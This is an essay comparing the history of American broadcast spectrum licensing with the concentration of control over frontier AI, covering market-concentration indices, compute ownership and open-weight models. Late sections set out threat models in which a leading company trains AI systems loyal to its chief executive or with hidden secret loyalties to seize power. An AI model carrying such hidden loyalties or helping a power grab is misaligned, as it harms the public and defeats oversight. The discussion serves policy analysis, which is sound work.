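# Lessons from Broadcast Spectrum Allocation for Preventing Concentrated Control of Frontier AI

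## Broadcast spectrum, frontier AI and the problem of concentrated control

Broadcast spectrum allocation is the process by which a government decides who may send radio and television signals, on which frequencies and under what conditions. From the 1920s on, governments used it to stop stations from interfering with each other's signals and to keep a handful of companies from deciding what a whole country would hear. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few developers able to build them. It has revived the worry about concentrated control, that a few private owners or a single government could decide how people may use a powerful technology and nobody else could check them.

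Broadcasting is a natural source of precedents because its regulators tried many remedies. They issued licenses, limited stations' transmitting power, capped how many stations one company could own, required owners to give others access, required balance on political questions and paid for public channels. Most of the evidence is American, and it begins with the problem of radio interference.

### Frequencies and interference

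A radio transmitter sends out a wave that repeats a fixed number of times per second, which is its frequency. Engineers in the 1920s measured frequency in kilocycles, or thousands of cycles per second (now called kilohertz). They also referred to wavelength, which gets shorter as frequency rises. A wave of 550 kilocycles is about 545 meters long, and one of 1,500 kilocycles is about 200 meters long. A listener chooses a station by tuning a receiver to its frequency.

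Two strong signals interfere when they reach the same receiver on the same or nearly the same frequency. If the frequencies are identical, the programs overlap. If they differ slightly, the waves combine into a tone whose pitch is the difference between the two frequencies, an effect called heterodyning. Stations at 1,000 and 1,003 kilocycles, for example, produce a steady whistle of 3,000 cycles per second. The Federal Radio Commission (1927), the first American agency responsible for regulating broadcasting, concluded after public hearings that channets had to be 10 kilocycles apart to prevent audible whistles. Stations in the same city had to be 50 kilocycles apart. A station broadcasting between two regular channels therefore spoiled three channels, its own and the ones above and below.

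A stronger transmitter serves a wider area but also interferes with other stations over a wider area, while two weak stations far apart can share a frequency without harm. On the AM band, where broadcasting began, the time of day also matters because signals travel much farther after dark. Most AM stations must still cut their power or shut down at night, as the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the present regulator, explains in *Why AM Radio Stations Must Reduce Power, Change Operations, or Cease Operations*. Preventing interference therefore requires settling each station's frequency, power, hours and location.

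### The breakdown of 1926

When American broadcasting began, nobody clearly had the authority to regulate it. Congress had passed the Radio Act of 1912 with ships and telegraph operators in mind. The Act required anyone who ran a transmitter to have a license from the Secretary of Commerce, but it gave the Secretary almost no guidance on what a license could forbid. Westinghouse opened station KDKA in Pittsburgh on November 2, 1920, by broadcasting the returns of that day's presidential election. *Documents of American Broadcasting* (Kahn, 1984) reports that fewer than 50 stations had joined it by the end of 1921, and that the number passed 500 a year later.

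Herbert Hoover, who became Secretary of Commerce in 1921, improvised rules for radio. He first put private broadcasters on two frequencies, then spread them over 96 channels and made stations share hours. In 1923 a federal appeals court held that he could not refuse a license to any qualified applicant, though the judges thought he could still choose the wavelength. By November 1925, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's account in *National Broadcasting Co. v. United States* (1943), there were almost 600 stations, with at least one on every channel, and 175 more applications were waiting. Hoover stopped granting new licenses despite the 1923 ruling.

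The Zenith Radio Corporation's license for a station at Mount Prospect, Illinois, allowed it to broadcast only from 10 to 12 on Thursday nights, and only if General Electric's Denver station did not want the time. Zenith went on the air at other hours, on a wavelength of 329.5 meters, which the Federal Radio Commission later listed among six that belonged to Canada. The government prosecuted, but on April 16, 1926, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found for the company in *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation*. Judge Wilkerson reasoned that Congress had written its own regulations into the 1912 Act and had withheld from the Secretary any power to add more. He found no rule from Congress for dividing time between Zenith and General Electric, and he warned against leaving room for "purely personal and arbitrary power".

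Hoover had lost the power to refuse licenses in 1923 and the power to attach his own limits to them in 1926. He asked the Justice Department what authority he still had. On July 8 the Acting Attorney General, William Donovan, replied that the Secretary had to issue a license on request and had no general authority over wavelengths, hours or power. Hoover gave up the next day and urged the stations to regulate themselves.

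Between July 1926 and February 1927, almost 200 new stations opened by the Supreme Court's count, or 250 according to a member of the Federal Radio Commission. Some older stations raised their power five- to tenfold. The Court wrote that "with everybody on the air, nobody could be heard." When the Commission took over, it found 129 stations on frequencies between the regular channels and 41 on or overlapping the Canadian channels.

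### The Acts of 1927 and 1934

President Coolidge asked Congress for a radio law in December 1926 and signed the *Radio Act* on February 23, 1927. The act kept control of all channels for the United States and allowed private parties the use of them, "but not the ownership thereof", for limited periods under license. It created the Federal Radio Commission, with five members and no more than three from one party, and gave it express authority over stations' frequency, power, hours and location. Licenses could run for up to three years, according to the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts. The act also directed the Commission to act as "public convenience, interest, or necessity" required, which supplied the rule that Judge Wilkerson had found missing and is now known as the public interest standard.

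The new commissioners had 732 stations to fit onto 89 channels. They believed interference would not end unless at least 400 stations closed, but Congress had given them no way to buy stations out. So in June 1927 they moved nearly every station to a new frequency, on sixty-day licenses, and made many stations share time. Zenith's station brought the first complaint, asking for 770 kilocycles instead of 1,140, and the commissioners refused.

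Seven years later, in the *Communications Act of 1934*, Congress replaced the Commission with the FCC and put telephone, telegraph and radio under one agency. The Act kept most of the 1927 rules for broadcasters and specified that a broadcaster is not a common carrier, which is a business, such as a telephone company, that must serve all comers on equal terms. Station owners could therefore decide who spoke on the air. Broadcast licenses now run for up to eight years (FCC, *The Public and Broadcasting*, 2019).

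Historians and economists still disagree about whether radio interference called for a licensing agency or only for enforceable property rights. *Governing complex externalities* (Hazlett, Palida and Weiss, 2023) argues that private owners with exclusive rights to frequencies can manage interference by contract, citing the crowded but working American cellular networks that developed after 1983. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors markets, reports the view that the early commercial stations wanted regulation to keep competitors out. The historian Richard John (2025) replies that every major group with money in radio wanted regulation, including the makers of receivers. Interference was real in all these accounts. The experience of 1926 cannot settle the dispute, since stations then had neither a licensing agency nor enforceable property rights.

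### Stations, networks and affiliates

The Supreme Court said that fear of monopoly also lay behind the 1927 Act. To understand that fear, one has to know how the industry worked. A station is a transmitter with a license to broadcast in a particular place. A network supplies one program to many stations at once, in the early days over telephone lines. An affiliate is a station that carries a network's programs under contract, though someone other than the network holds its license.

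The telephone company AT&T built the first network and kept rival broadcasters off its wires until 1926, when the threat of an antitrust suit led it to sell its New York station to the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) for a million dollars. RCA's subsidiary, the National Broadcasting Company (NBC), started the first regular network that year with 24 stations, according to the FCC (1977). The Columbia Broadcasting System (CBS) followed in 1927.

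By the end of 1938 the United States had 660 commercial radio stations. NBC held the licenses of 10 and CBS held 8, which was less than 3 percent of the total. Yet 341 stations were owned by or affiliated with the national networks, and NBC and CBS together controlled more than 85 percent of the country's night-time transmitting power, mostly through contracts.

The FCC licenses stations but not networks as such. To restrict the networks' contracts in 1941, it therefore had to regulate the stations, adopting rules that denied a license to any station that agreed to certain terms. The Supreme Court upheld the rules in 1943. Regulators with authority over one part of an industry can sometimes use that authority to influence another part, provided the two depend on each other.

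### How a frontier model reaches its users

The AI industry also has parts that depend on each other. Specialized chips are the base. Companies such as Nvidia design them, and very few factories, chiefly TSMC's in Taiwan, can make the most advanced ones. Data centers, the next layer, are large buildings that house the chips and supply them with electricity, cooling and fast connections. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google own many of them and rent out capacity. Chips and data centers together are known as compute.

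An AI developer uses compute to train a model, which is a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers step by step until the model predicts text well, and further training teaches it to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Developers spend most of the money on chips, electricity and skilled staff, but the finished model is a file that costs almost nothing to copy.

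A developer can keep that file on its own or rented servers and sell access to the model over the internet, charging by subscription or by the amount of text processed. It can then change the terms or cut off a customer at any time. Alternatively, it can publish the weights, which makes the model open-weight. Anyone with enough hardware can then run and modify the model, and the developer cannot take it back.

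The last layer is the application, the product people use directly, such as a chatbot, a coding tool or an assistant inside a hospital's records system. Some applications come from developers, and others come from firms that rent a developer's model. Those firms are roughly like NBC's affiliates, which ran their own businesses on material that NBC supplied under contract. One company can occupy every layer, as Google does by designing chips, owning data centers, training models and selling applications. Another may own only the model and depend on suppliers for the rest. Counting the companies that sell chatbots is therefore a poor way to learn who could shut those products off.

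### Private owners and governments

A private company that dominates a technology can overcharge, exclude rivals and favor its own opinions, but courts and legislatures can restrain it. A government that dominates the same technology is harder to restrain, because it commands many of the people who would have to do it. American radio licensing allowed for government control from the start, since the Radio Act of 1912 required every license to provide that the President could close the station, or let a government department use it, in time of "war or public peril or disaster".

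The usual remedy for private concentration is a stronger government, but a government that can refuse a company can also ask for something in return for its approval. Henry Bellows, one of the first radio commissioners, saw this problem within weeks of taking office. He told the League of Women Voters in April 1927 that Congress had forbidden the Commission to censor programs, but that the shortage of channels forced on it "a censorship of the most extraordinary kind", because it had to approve some applicants and reject others according to its own idea of the public interest.

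In an example John gives from the 1930s, President Franklin Roosevelt hoped that the FCC would limit newspaper publishers' ownership of radio stations. Such a limit would have spread ownership of the media, but it would also have weakened the publishers and strengthened the President. Roosevelt expected kinder treatment from broadcasters than from publishers, because the FCC's licensing power gave his administration leverage over stations that no agency had over newspapers. The FCC did not impose the limit in those years.

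Limiting government power can leave private power unchecked. Judge Wilkerson protected Zenith from an official's discretion, but within months any station with a strong transmitter could drown out a weaker one. AI policy faces the same tradeoff. An agency that licenses frontier developers might stop a reckless or dominant firm, but it might also pressure the firms it licenses to make their models friendlier to the government in power. A law that kept government out altogether would leave decisions about the models to whoever owned them.

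### Measuring concentration

Arguments about concentration go more smoothly with a number, and economists commonly use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. To compute it, take each owner's percentage share of the market, square it, and add up the squares. Suppose four owners hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent:

40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000

A pure monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. A market with *n* owners of equal size scores 10,000/*n*, because each holds 100/*n* percent. Dividing 10,000 by the index therefore gives the number of equal-sized owners that would produce the same score, here 10,000/3,000, or about 3.3. The result is below four because the four owners are unequal and squaring gives larger owners more weight. If the two smallest owners merged, the index would rise to 3,400 and the equivalent number would fall to about 2.9.

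How concentrated a market appears depends heavily on what is counted. In 1938 the licenses that NBC and CBS held added less than 4 points to an index of commercial station ownership. But the two companies had more than 85 percent of night-time transmitting power between them, which gives an index of at least 3,600 however they divided it. Measures of concentration in AI will likewise depend on whether they count chips, revenue, users or the strongest models. The index also doesn't measure government power. A market of fifty equal owners scores 200 even if one official can revoke all fifty licenses.

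### Four questions for each instrument

Licenses, ownership caps, access duties and the other broadcasting instruments worked in such different ways that comparing them takes a common set of questions.

1. What did the instrument grip? In other words, what could the regulator actually withhold, inspect or forbid?
2. What did it measurably change?
3. How did owners evade it, or how did courts and politicians undo it?
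4. Does AI have an equivalent point of control?

Hoover's licensing is a small test case. It controlled transmitters by limiting their wavelength, power and hours. In Kahn's account, it kept interference tolerable for about two years after 1923 with the cooperation of most stations. Then one company ignored its schedule, a judge read the statute strictly, and the arrangement collapsed within three months.

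The fourth question is harder. Transmitters are well suited to regulation because they cannot reach listeners without emitting a signal that an inspector with a receiver can trace. Data centers full of advanced chips are also somewhat hard to hide, because they are large, expensive and use a lot of electricity. The same is partly true of a model that a developer runs on its own servers, as long as the regulator can reach the developer. Use of published weights is very hard to detect, since thousands of people may hold copies and run them without telling anyone.

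## Whether frontier AI is concentrating or spreading power

As of late 2026, at least three companies sell AI models of nearly equal ability, and anyone with enough hardware can run free models that are some months behind. But five American companies own most of the world's AI chips, and the cost of staying at the frontier keeps multiplying. Power can therefore be spreading in one layer of the industry while concentrating in another. Forecasters disagree mostly about whether the leading developers will stay close in ability once AI does much of the work of improving AI.

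### The natural-monopoly argument

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several could. Water supply is the usual example, because a second set of pipes under the same street adds cost without bringing anyone more water. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the market for the most capable AI models also tends toward natural monopoly.

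Their main reason is economies of scale. A developer pays a large fixed cost *F* to train a model and then a small cost *c* for each unit of output. If it sells *q* units, its average cost per unit is

*F*/*q* + *c*

Suppose training costs $5 billion and each unit costs $2 to produce. A developer that sells 1 billion units has an average cost of $7, and one that sells 5 billion has an average cost of $3. The larger developer can charge $4 and make a profit. If the smaller one matches that price, it earns back only $2 billion of the $5 billion it spent on training.

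Vipra and Korinek added that one company can build several models more cheaply than separate companies can, that early leaders keep an advantage if they continue spending, and that newcomers struggle to get enough talent, data and compute. A Google engineer's memo, leaked in May 2023, had claimed instead that the market had no significant barriers to entry. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition behind the frontier, much of it from open models, but only one or a few producers at the frontier, which governments might have to regulate like public utilities. They thought this concentration could have one benefit, since a company with few rivals has less reason to rush out products and skimp on safety research.

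The part about costs has held up. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is about a ninetyfold increase in the annual rate. Some of the money pays for answering customers' requests, a cost that grows with sales and so isn't fixed, but a newcomer would still need billions of dollars to compete.

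The monopoly has not emerged, though. Vipra and Korinek called OpenAI the clear market leader in 2023. In November 2026, the blogger Zvi (2026) reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one broad index of capabilities and trailed it by three points on another. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) wrote in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other over the previous couple of years.

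The formula suggests that several companies could survive if the whole market grows quickly, because *q* then rises for everyone and even the third-largest seller can cover its training costs. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Compute has also been scarce, and the price of renting AI chips rose about 30 percent in early 2026. A developer that has already sold all the computing time it can get cannot take its rivals' customers by cutting prices. Models also lead for only a few months, so each new generation gives other developers another chance to lead.

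This is consistent with Vipra and Korinek, who allowed for a small number of producers. It suggests that high fixed costs alone produce an oligopoly (a market with a few large sellers) as long as demand keeps growing and investors keep paying.

### How concentrated each layer is

The economist Piyush Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, computed the HHI for layers of the industry from finished models back to minerals. American antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800. The table shows the HHI for five of these layers and the number of equal-sized owners that would produce it.

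| Layer | Basis of the shares | HHI | Equal-sized owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Use through the service OpenRouter, July 2026 | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | Cloud infrastructure market, 2025 | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip | Suppliers, 2025 | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor | Suppliers, 2025 | 8,100 | 1.2 |
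| Machines that print the finest circuits | Sole maker, ASML | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

The AI supply chain becomes much more concentrated closer to its physical inputs. TSMC does about 90 percent of advanced chip packaging, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Either company could hold up everyone who depends on it, though neither sells AI models.

The low figure for models may be too low. OpenRouter passes software developers' requests on to many companies' models, so its customers are people who shop around. Its data leave out people who pay OpenAI directly for ChatGPT and companies that have their own contracts with Anthropic. Akimitsu calls the measure a snapshot of one platform. He also reports an even lower index, about 490, for the organizations that released frontier models in 2025, but that sample contains 164 models, and very few of them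 can have been among the most capable of their time.

The result is different when Akimitsu groups the same models by their developers' nationality instead of by company. The index rises from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, although the 2026 figure covers only 23 models through July. The United States and China account for nearly all of the index. In 2025, Chinese organizations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones released 68. A market can therefore have many sellers while only two governments have authority over most of them.

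### Who owns the chips

Akimitsu's cloud figure is a proxy for the ownership of compute, which Epoch AI estimates more directly. It converts each type of AI chip into Nvidia H100 equivalents based on how many operations the chip can perform per second. By that measure, Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about 25 percent, or 5 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All Chinese companies together had just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips or computing time they rented abroad.

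These shares are enough for a rough HHI. Meta owned about 10 percent, which leaves 36 points for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The index is lowest if those three hold 12 percent each:

25² + 10² + 3 × 12² = 625 + 100 + 432 = 1,157

It is highest if one of the three equals Google at 25 percent and a second holds the other 11:

25² + 10² + 25² + 11² = 625 + 100 + 625 + 121 = 1,471

The other 29 percent of the world's compute adds at most about 140 points if nobody outside the five owns more than 5 percent. The index for compute ownership is therefore between 1,160 and 1,610, equivalent to six to nine equal owners. This is moderate concentration by antitrust standards, and about the same as in the cloud market.

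Chip supply appears more concentrated than chip ownership. Akimitsu credits one firm, evidently Nvidia, with about 86 percent of AI accelerators, which would put the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for chip supply at 7,396 or more. That share looks too high for compute as a whole, because Google's own chips account for almost 4 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents in Epoch's count. It probably describes the chips that customers can buy. Even a 70 percent share would add 4,900 points to the index by itself.

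Ownership figures also go out of date quickly. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports a later Epoch count of more than 60 very large AI data centers, finished or under construction, as of July 2026, with only three in China. All the sites together represented about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 percent of the world's deployed compute, which implies a world total of about 44 million. If that is right, the world's stock more than doubled in about half a year, and each owner's share may have changed.

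### Who uses them

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented compute under the cloud company that owns it, not the developer that uses it. OpenAI gets most of its compute from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic gets most of its compute from Google and Amazon. A cloud company that also builds models, as Google does, competes with developers that rent from it. Tom Wheeler, a former FCC chairman, told a Washington panel that three companies hold two-thirds of American cloud compute capacity (Broadband Breakfast, *Brookings Panelists*, 2025).

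The leading developers don't yet use most of the compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used perhaps 10 to 15 percent of the compute operating at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half. Much of the rest is used to recommend videos and advertisements, run smaller developers' models or do scientific work. Epoch calls these figures more tentative than its usual data because Google and Meta do not disclose how much of their compute goes to frontier models.

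The leaders' share is rising, however. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock tripled. Epoch works out what would happen if OpenAI and Anthropic began with a combined 20 percent and kept growing at that pace. Each year their share would be multiplied by 4/3:

- After two and a half years: 20 × (4/3)^2.5 ≈ 41 percent
- After five years: 20 × (4/3)^5 ≈ 84 percent

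This illustration is not a forecast, but some 2026 deals fit it. Elon Musk's xAI built two of the largest AI data centers in Memphis to train its own models. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of the first and part of the second to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year.

Dylan Patel, who founded the research firm SemiAnalysis, expects the same two companies to control most of the world's available AI compute by 2028. According to the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻's *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, he expects them to be taking half of all new capacity by the end of 2027, in chips that do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. More efficient chips alone would not give them a majority, because whoever takes the other half gets efficient chips too. If the two companies start with a small share of existing compute and take half of the additions, they stay below half of the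 total. For Patel's forecast to hold, they would have to take well over half of the capacity that comes online in 2028.

Developers may run short of money to keep expanding compute. Spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of gross world product by Epoch's estimate, and it takes up most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies. Once the leading developers have absorbed the spare compute, growing compute at the old rate would require capital spending to more than double every year. Epoch thinks that is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. For now, lenders and investors seem willing to fund the expansion. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute.

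An AI bust could concentrate the industry faster than the boom has. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, compares AI with the railroads and warns that dominant firms could absorb their rivals after a crash unless regulators act first. Companies that borrowed to build data centers need their revenue to keep growing, and if it stalls they have to sell. The most likely buyers are firms with large profits from other businesses, such as search advertising or online retail. Smaller developers would then have fewer companies to rent computing power from, and those that ran out of money might sell their whole business, including their equipment.

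### Open-weight models and falling prices

Open-weight models are the strongest force spreading power over frontier AI. When a developer publishes a model's weights, any cloud company can offer the model, and competition pushes its price down toward the cost of the computing time. Developers of closed models can then charge extra only for what their models do better. They also have less power to exclude customers, because a customer they cut off can switch to an open model, with some loss of quality.

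The lag between closed and open models limits this effect. The lag is how long open models take to match an ability that a closed model has reached, so it depends on which ability one tests. The best open-weight models are now Chinese and some months behind the closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI described open models like those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek as "not too far behind in quality." Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of activity on OpenRouter that July, by Akimitsu's figures, although Chinese companies own only about 5 percent of the world's compute. Even allowing for the kind of customers OpenRouter attracts, a country can evidently distribute models widely without owning many chips.

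Falling costs help the followers too, but in a particular way. AI chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, according to Epoch, so the same training run costs about 23 percent less a year later:

1 − 1/1.3 ≈ 0.23

Cheaper compute and better training methods spread last year's abilities to more companies. The newest abilities stay expensive because the leading developers have been increasing their computing power about fourfold a year. Last year's abilities may be enough for a hospital that wants to summarize records, but they are less useful to a government trying to protect its networks from an attacker with this year's model.

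Publishing a model's weights is an imperfect safeguard against concentrated power. Whoever runs the model still needs chips, which come from the same few suppliers. A developer that published its last model can keep its next one private, and a country whose developers depend on another country's weights has no say in that decision. Vipra and Korinek also pointed out that publication adds to safety risks, because malicious users can get the models too.

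### Four possible markets

Maximilian Gahntz, a Mozilla fellow writing with European policy in mind, argues in *Who Wins AI?* (2026) that nobody can yet tell which of these forces will prevail. Gahntz sorts the possible outcomes by how interchangeable models become, which economists call commoditization, and how much capital it takes to build a competitive model.

| Scenario | Interchangeable models? | Capital needed | What would lead to it | Where power would lie |
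|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Training and running models becomes much cheaper, and more companies catch up | With applications and distribution, on top of a few firms' cloud and chips |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Leading models become hard to tell apart but stay expensive to build | With the owners of infrastructure |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only the general-purpose ones | Low | Private data and close ties to an industry matter more than scale | With specialists in each field, and still with infrastructure |
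| Big AI | No | High | Scaling keeps paying off, and each generation needs more compute, data and capital | With a few frontier developers and large technology companies |

"Brent Crude" refers to the oil benchmark. One barrel is as good as another, but drilling is so expensive that only large companies do it. Gahntz thinks only the Big AI scenario would justify the current valuations of the frontier developers. Chip and compute suppliers do well in all four scenarios, and every scenario carries a risk of excessive concentration somewhere. Gahntz therefore recommends policies that would help in most of them, such as making it easier to switch cloud providers.

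Evidence from 2026 favors the two scenarios with high capital requirements. Whether models are interchangeable is harder to judge. Cotra considers ChatGPT and Claude fairly interchangeable, which points to Brent Crude AI, and businesses with ordinary tasks already have something like Generic AI in the open-weight models. But Epoch attributes the leaders' rapid growth in early 2026 largely to demand for coding and agents, and customers who could get the same results from a cheap model would have had no reason to pay the leaders' prices. Customers' choices over the next few model generations will probably be a better guide to the market than any index of market shares. If they keep paying extra for a lead of a few months, the market is closer to Big AI.

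### When AI speeds up AI research

All four scenarios describe a market with prices, customers and competitors. Cotra worries that one company could leave its competitors behind so quickly that the market would no longer restrain it.

Her argument begins with the present gap of a few months. Suppose that AI systems become good enough at AI research to make it much faster, and that each improved system speeds up the next improvement. The leader's advantage in calendar time may stay the same, but it now contains far more progress. If a model's ability, on some measure, doubles every *D* months, a developer with a lead of *L* months is ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*). A three-month lead has the following effects:

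- With a doubling every six months, the leader is ahead by a factor of about 1.4.
- With a doubling every month, it is ahead by a factor of 8.
- With a doubling every two weeks, it is ahead by a factor of about 64.

Cotra thinks there is a good chance that a company a few months ahead at the critical time would soon have AI vastly more powerful than any competitor's. People increasingly need AI to defend themselves against AI, for instance to find weaknesses in software before attackers do. If only one company's systems were good enough, the police and the military would have to rely on them, and the company could have trained those systems to be loyal to its chief executive. It could also keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, likewise treat exclusive access to powerful AI, AI workforces loyal to an institution's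 leaders, and hard-to-detect secret loyalties as risk factors for a seizure of power.

Open-weight models would offer little protection if AI progress became fast. Trailing the leader by some months is tolerable while progress is slow, but fast progress would turn that lag into an enormous gap in capability, just as it would widen the leader's advantage over its closest rival.

Cotra doubts that keeping several companies similarly capable would prevent concentrated power, because a tighter race leaves less time for safety work and nobody knows how to keep companies level. She proposes requiring developers to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. An outside party would have to verify that developers met both requirements.

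Much depends on how quickly AI speeds up AI research. If that research also needs long experiments on scarce chips, better AI researchers would spend part of their time waiting for compute, and the doubling time would shrink less than the argument requires. A developer that rents its compute could also lose it, since Amazon, Google or Microsoft could refuse service, or the government could order them to. That threat would constrain Anthropic or OpenAI more than Google, which owns a quarter of the world's compute. Cutting off compute also works only if someone notices the problem in time, and outsiders would see little if a company kept its best models private.

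### An estimate of extreme concentration

Power today is unequal but far from unified. *Extreme power concentration*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, notes that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 percent. But almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections.

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the LessWrong user nonplus (2026), gives the most explicit forecast of how much more concentrated power could become. Published on November 26, 2026 in the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, it puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 percent. The estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the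 people in charge of them intend.

Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic leader who teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only company leaders add up to about 8 percent, or roughly a third of the total. The author gives the lower figure mainly because the company's own government would probably notice the growing threat and could step in. This is a direct objection to Cotra's scenario, although she might answer that a government already dependent on the company's AI could no longer step in. Linch, commenting on her essay, thought that the government taking control of AI companies was "a much more likely scenario".

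These numbers are rough, and the author describes the ranges as wide. The author combined gut estimates for the various routes with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can catch inconsistencies, such as a route that seems more likely than one of the steps it depends on, but it cannot be more reliable than the guesses it combines. Nobody can check the forecast against past cases, because no group of 25 people has ever controlled the world.

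The 23 percent is also conditional. Someone who thought superintelligence this century 70 percent likely, and a solution to alignment 60 percent likely if it came, would multiply:

0.70 × 0.60 × 0.23 ≈ 0.10

That gives about a 10 percent chance of reaching this outcome by these routes. The estimate leaves out worlds in which alignment fails, where the danger is that no human is in control, and worlds without superintelligence, where a few companies or governments could still gain great power more slowly. The ranking of the routes may be more reliable than the total. If the ranking is right, there is at least as much reason to worry about what a government could do with frontier AI as about what the companies could do alone, and reason to be wary of remedies that place the companies under a single official's control.

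## Whether AI is scarce in the way radio frequencies were

American law lets newspaper owners print what they like, but for decades it let officials choose who could broadcast and required those broadcasters to air opposing views. The usual justification was the scarcity rationale, which holds that government may regulate broadcasters more than newspapers because there are too few frequencies for everyone who wants one. If AI is scarce in the same sense, its regulators could use the same justification.

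The classic statement of the scarcity rationale is Justice Felix Frankfurter's 1943 Supreme Court opinion upholding the FCC's network rules. Radio, he wrote, "inherently is not available to all", so the government must turn some applicants away. The Court repeated the point in 1969, when it upheld the fairness doctrine, which required broadcasters to cover controversial public issues and air contrasting views on them. If 100 people want licenses and only 10 frequencies exist, 90 must go without. The Court has never applied the argument to newspapers, and it declined to extend it to cable television in 1994 and to the internet in 1997.

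### Coase's objection

The economist Ronald Coase argued in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959) that the Court had misunderstood the problem. He observed that almost everything useful is limited in supply, including land, labor, capital and Rembrandts, but nobody asks a federal commission to decide who should own a Rembrandt. People who want more of a scarce thing pay for it, and the higher price leads others to use less. Coase saw nothing in broadcasting technology that ruled this out.

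He explained the chaos of 1926 by comparing radio to a field. If one person could plant a crop on the field, a second could build a house over the crop, and a third could tear down the house and park cars there, the result would be chaos, but only because nobody owned the field. By the same reasoning, interference shows that users of radio need clearly defined rights, such as the right to use a certain frequency at a certain power in a certain place.

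Coase accepted that the law must define those rights, but the government could still leave the choice of who holds them to a sale. Private buyers were already paying for frequencies. Hazlett, Porter and Smith (2011) point out in *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* that station owners sold their stations with the licenses attached, so the second owner had to pay for a license that the first had received free.

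Coase's last step was to let the holders of rights trade them and change their terms. Suppose station A could earn an extra $50,000 a year by raising its power, and the added interference would cost station B $30,000. A fixed limit on power blocks the change and wastes $20,000 a year. If the stations can bargain, it goes ahead whoever starts with the right:

- If B has the right to be free of interference, A can pay B something between $30,000 and $50,000 to accept it.
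- If A has the right to raise its power, B would pay at most $30,000 to stop it, which is too little.

The initial assignment of rights affects only which station ends up richer. The same reasoning applies to choices between industries. In a passage quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Applied Transaction Cost Economics* (2023), Coase asked why the FCC, rather than prices, should determine whether a frequency goes to the police, a taxi company, an oil company looking for deposits or a broadcaster.

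The argument depends on bargaining being practical, and Coase conceded that it may not be when many people have to agree. H. H. Goldin, an FCC official, raised this problem in 1965, writing that radio signals can interfere hundreds of miles away and across borders, and that a bargain would have to include hundreds of licensees and millions of listeners. Later experience mostly supported Coase where the FCC gave companies broad rights over a band of frequencies, as with cellular telephones. The FCC began auctioning such licenses in 1994.

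But a price system allocates frequencies to the highest bidder, which may be a company that already owns many. Coase's argument is about getting the most value out of a resource, but Congress in 1927 also feared monopoly. A market in frequencies would have needed something like antitrust law to keep control dispersed.

### How the FCC made television channels scarcer

Physics limits how many stations can share the air, but regulators decide how to allocate channels within that limit. In 1948 the FCC stopped processing applications for new television stations while it worked out a national plan. Its *Sixth Report and Order* ended the freeze in April 1952. The order assigned particular channels to particular cities and set minimum distances between stations on the same channel. TV Technology's *Fifty Years Of UHF TV* (2002) describes it as having completely reshaped the industry.

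The plan had 12 channels in the very high frequency (VHF) band, which television already used, and 70 in the ultra-high frequency (UHF) band, which was new to it. The FCC put both kinds in the same cities, as the federal appeals court in Washington explained in a later dispute over a channel in Springfield, Illinois (D.C. Circuit, 1963). The plan greatly increased the number of channels, but UHF stations would need years to build an audience while competing with VHF stations that already had one.

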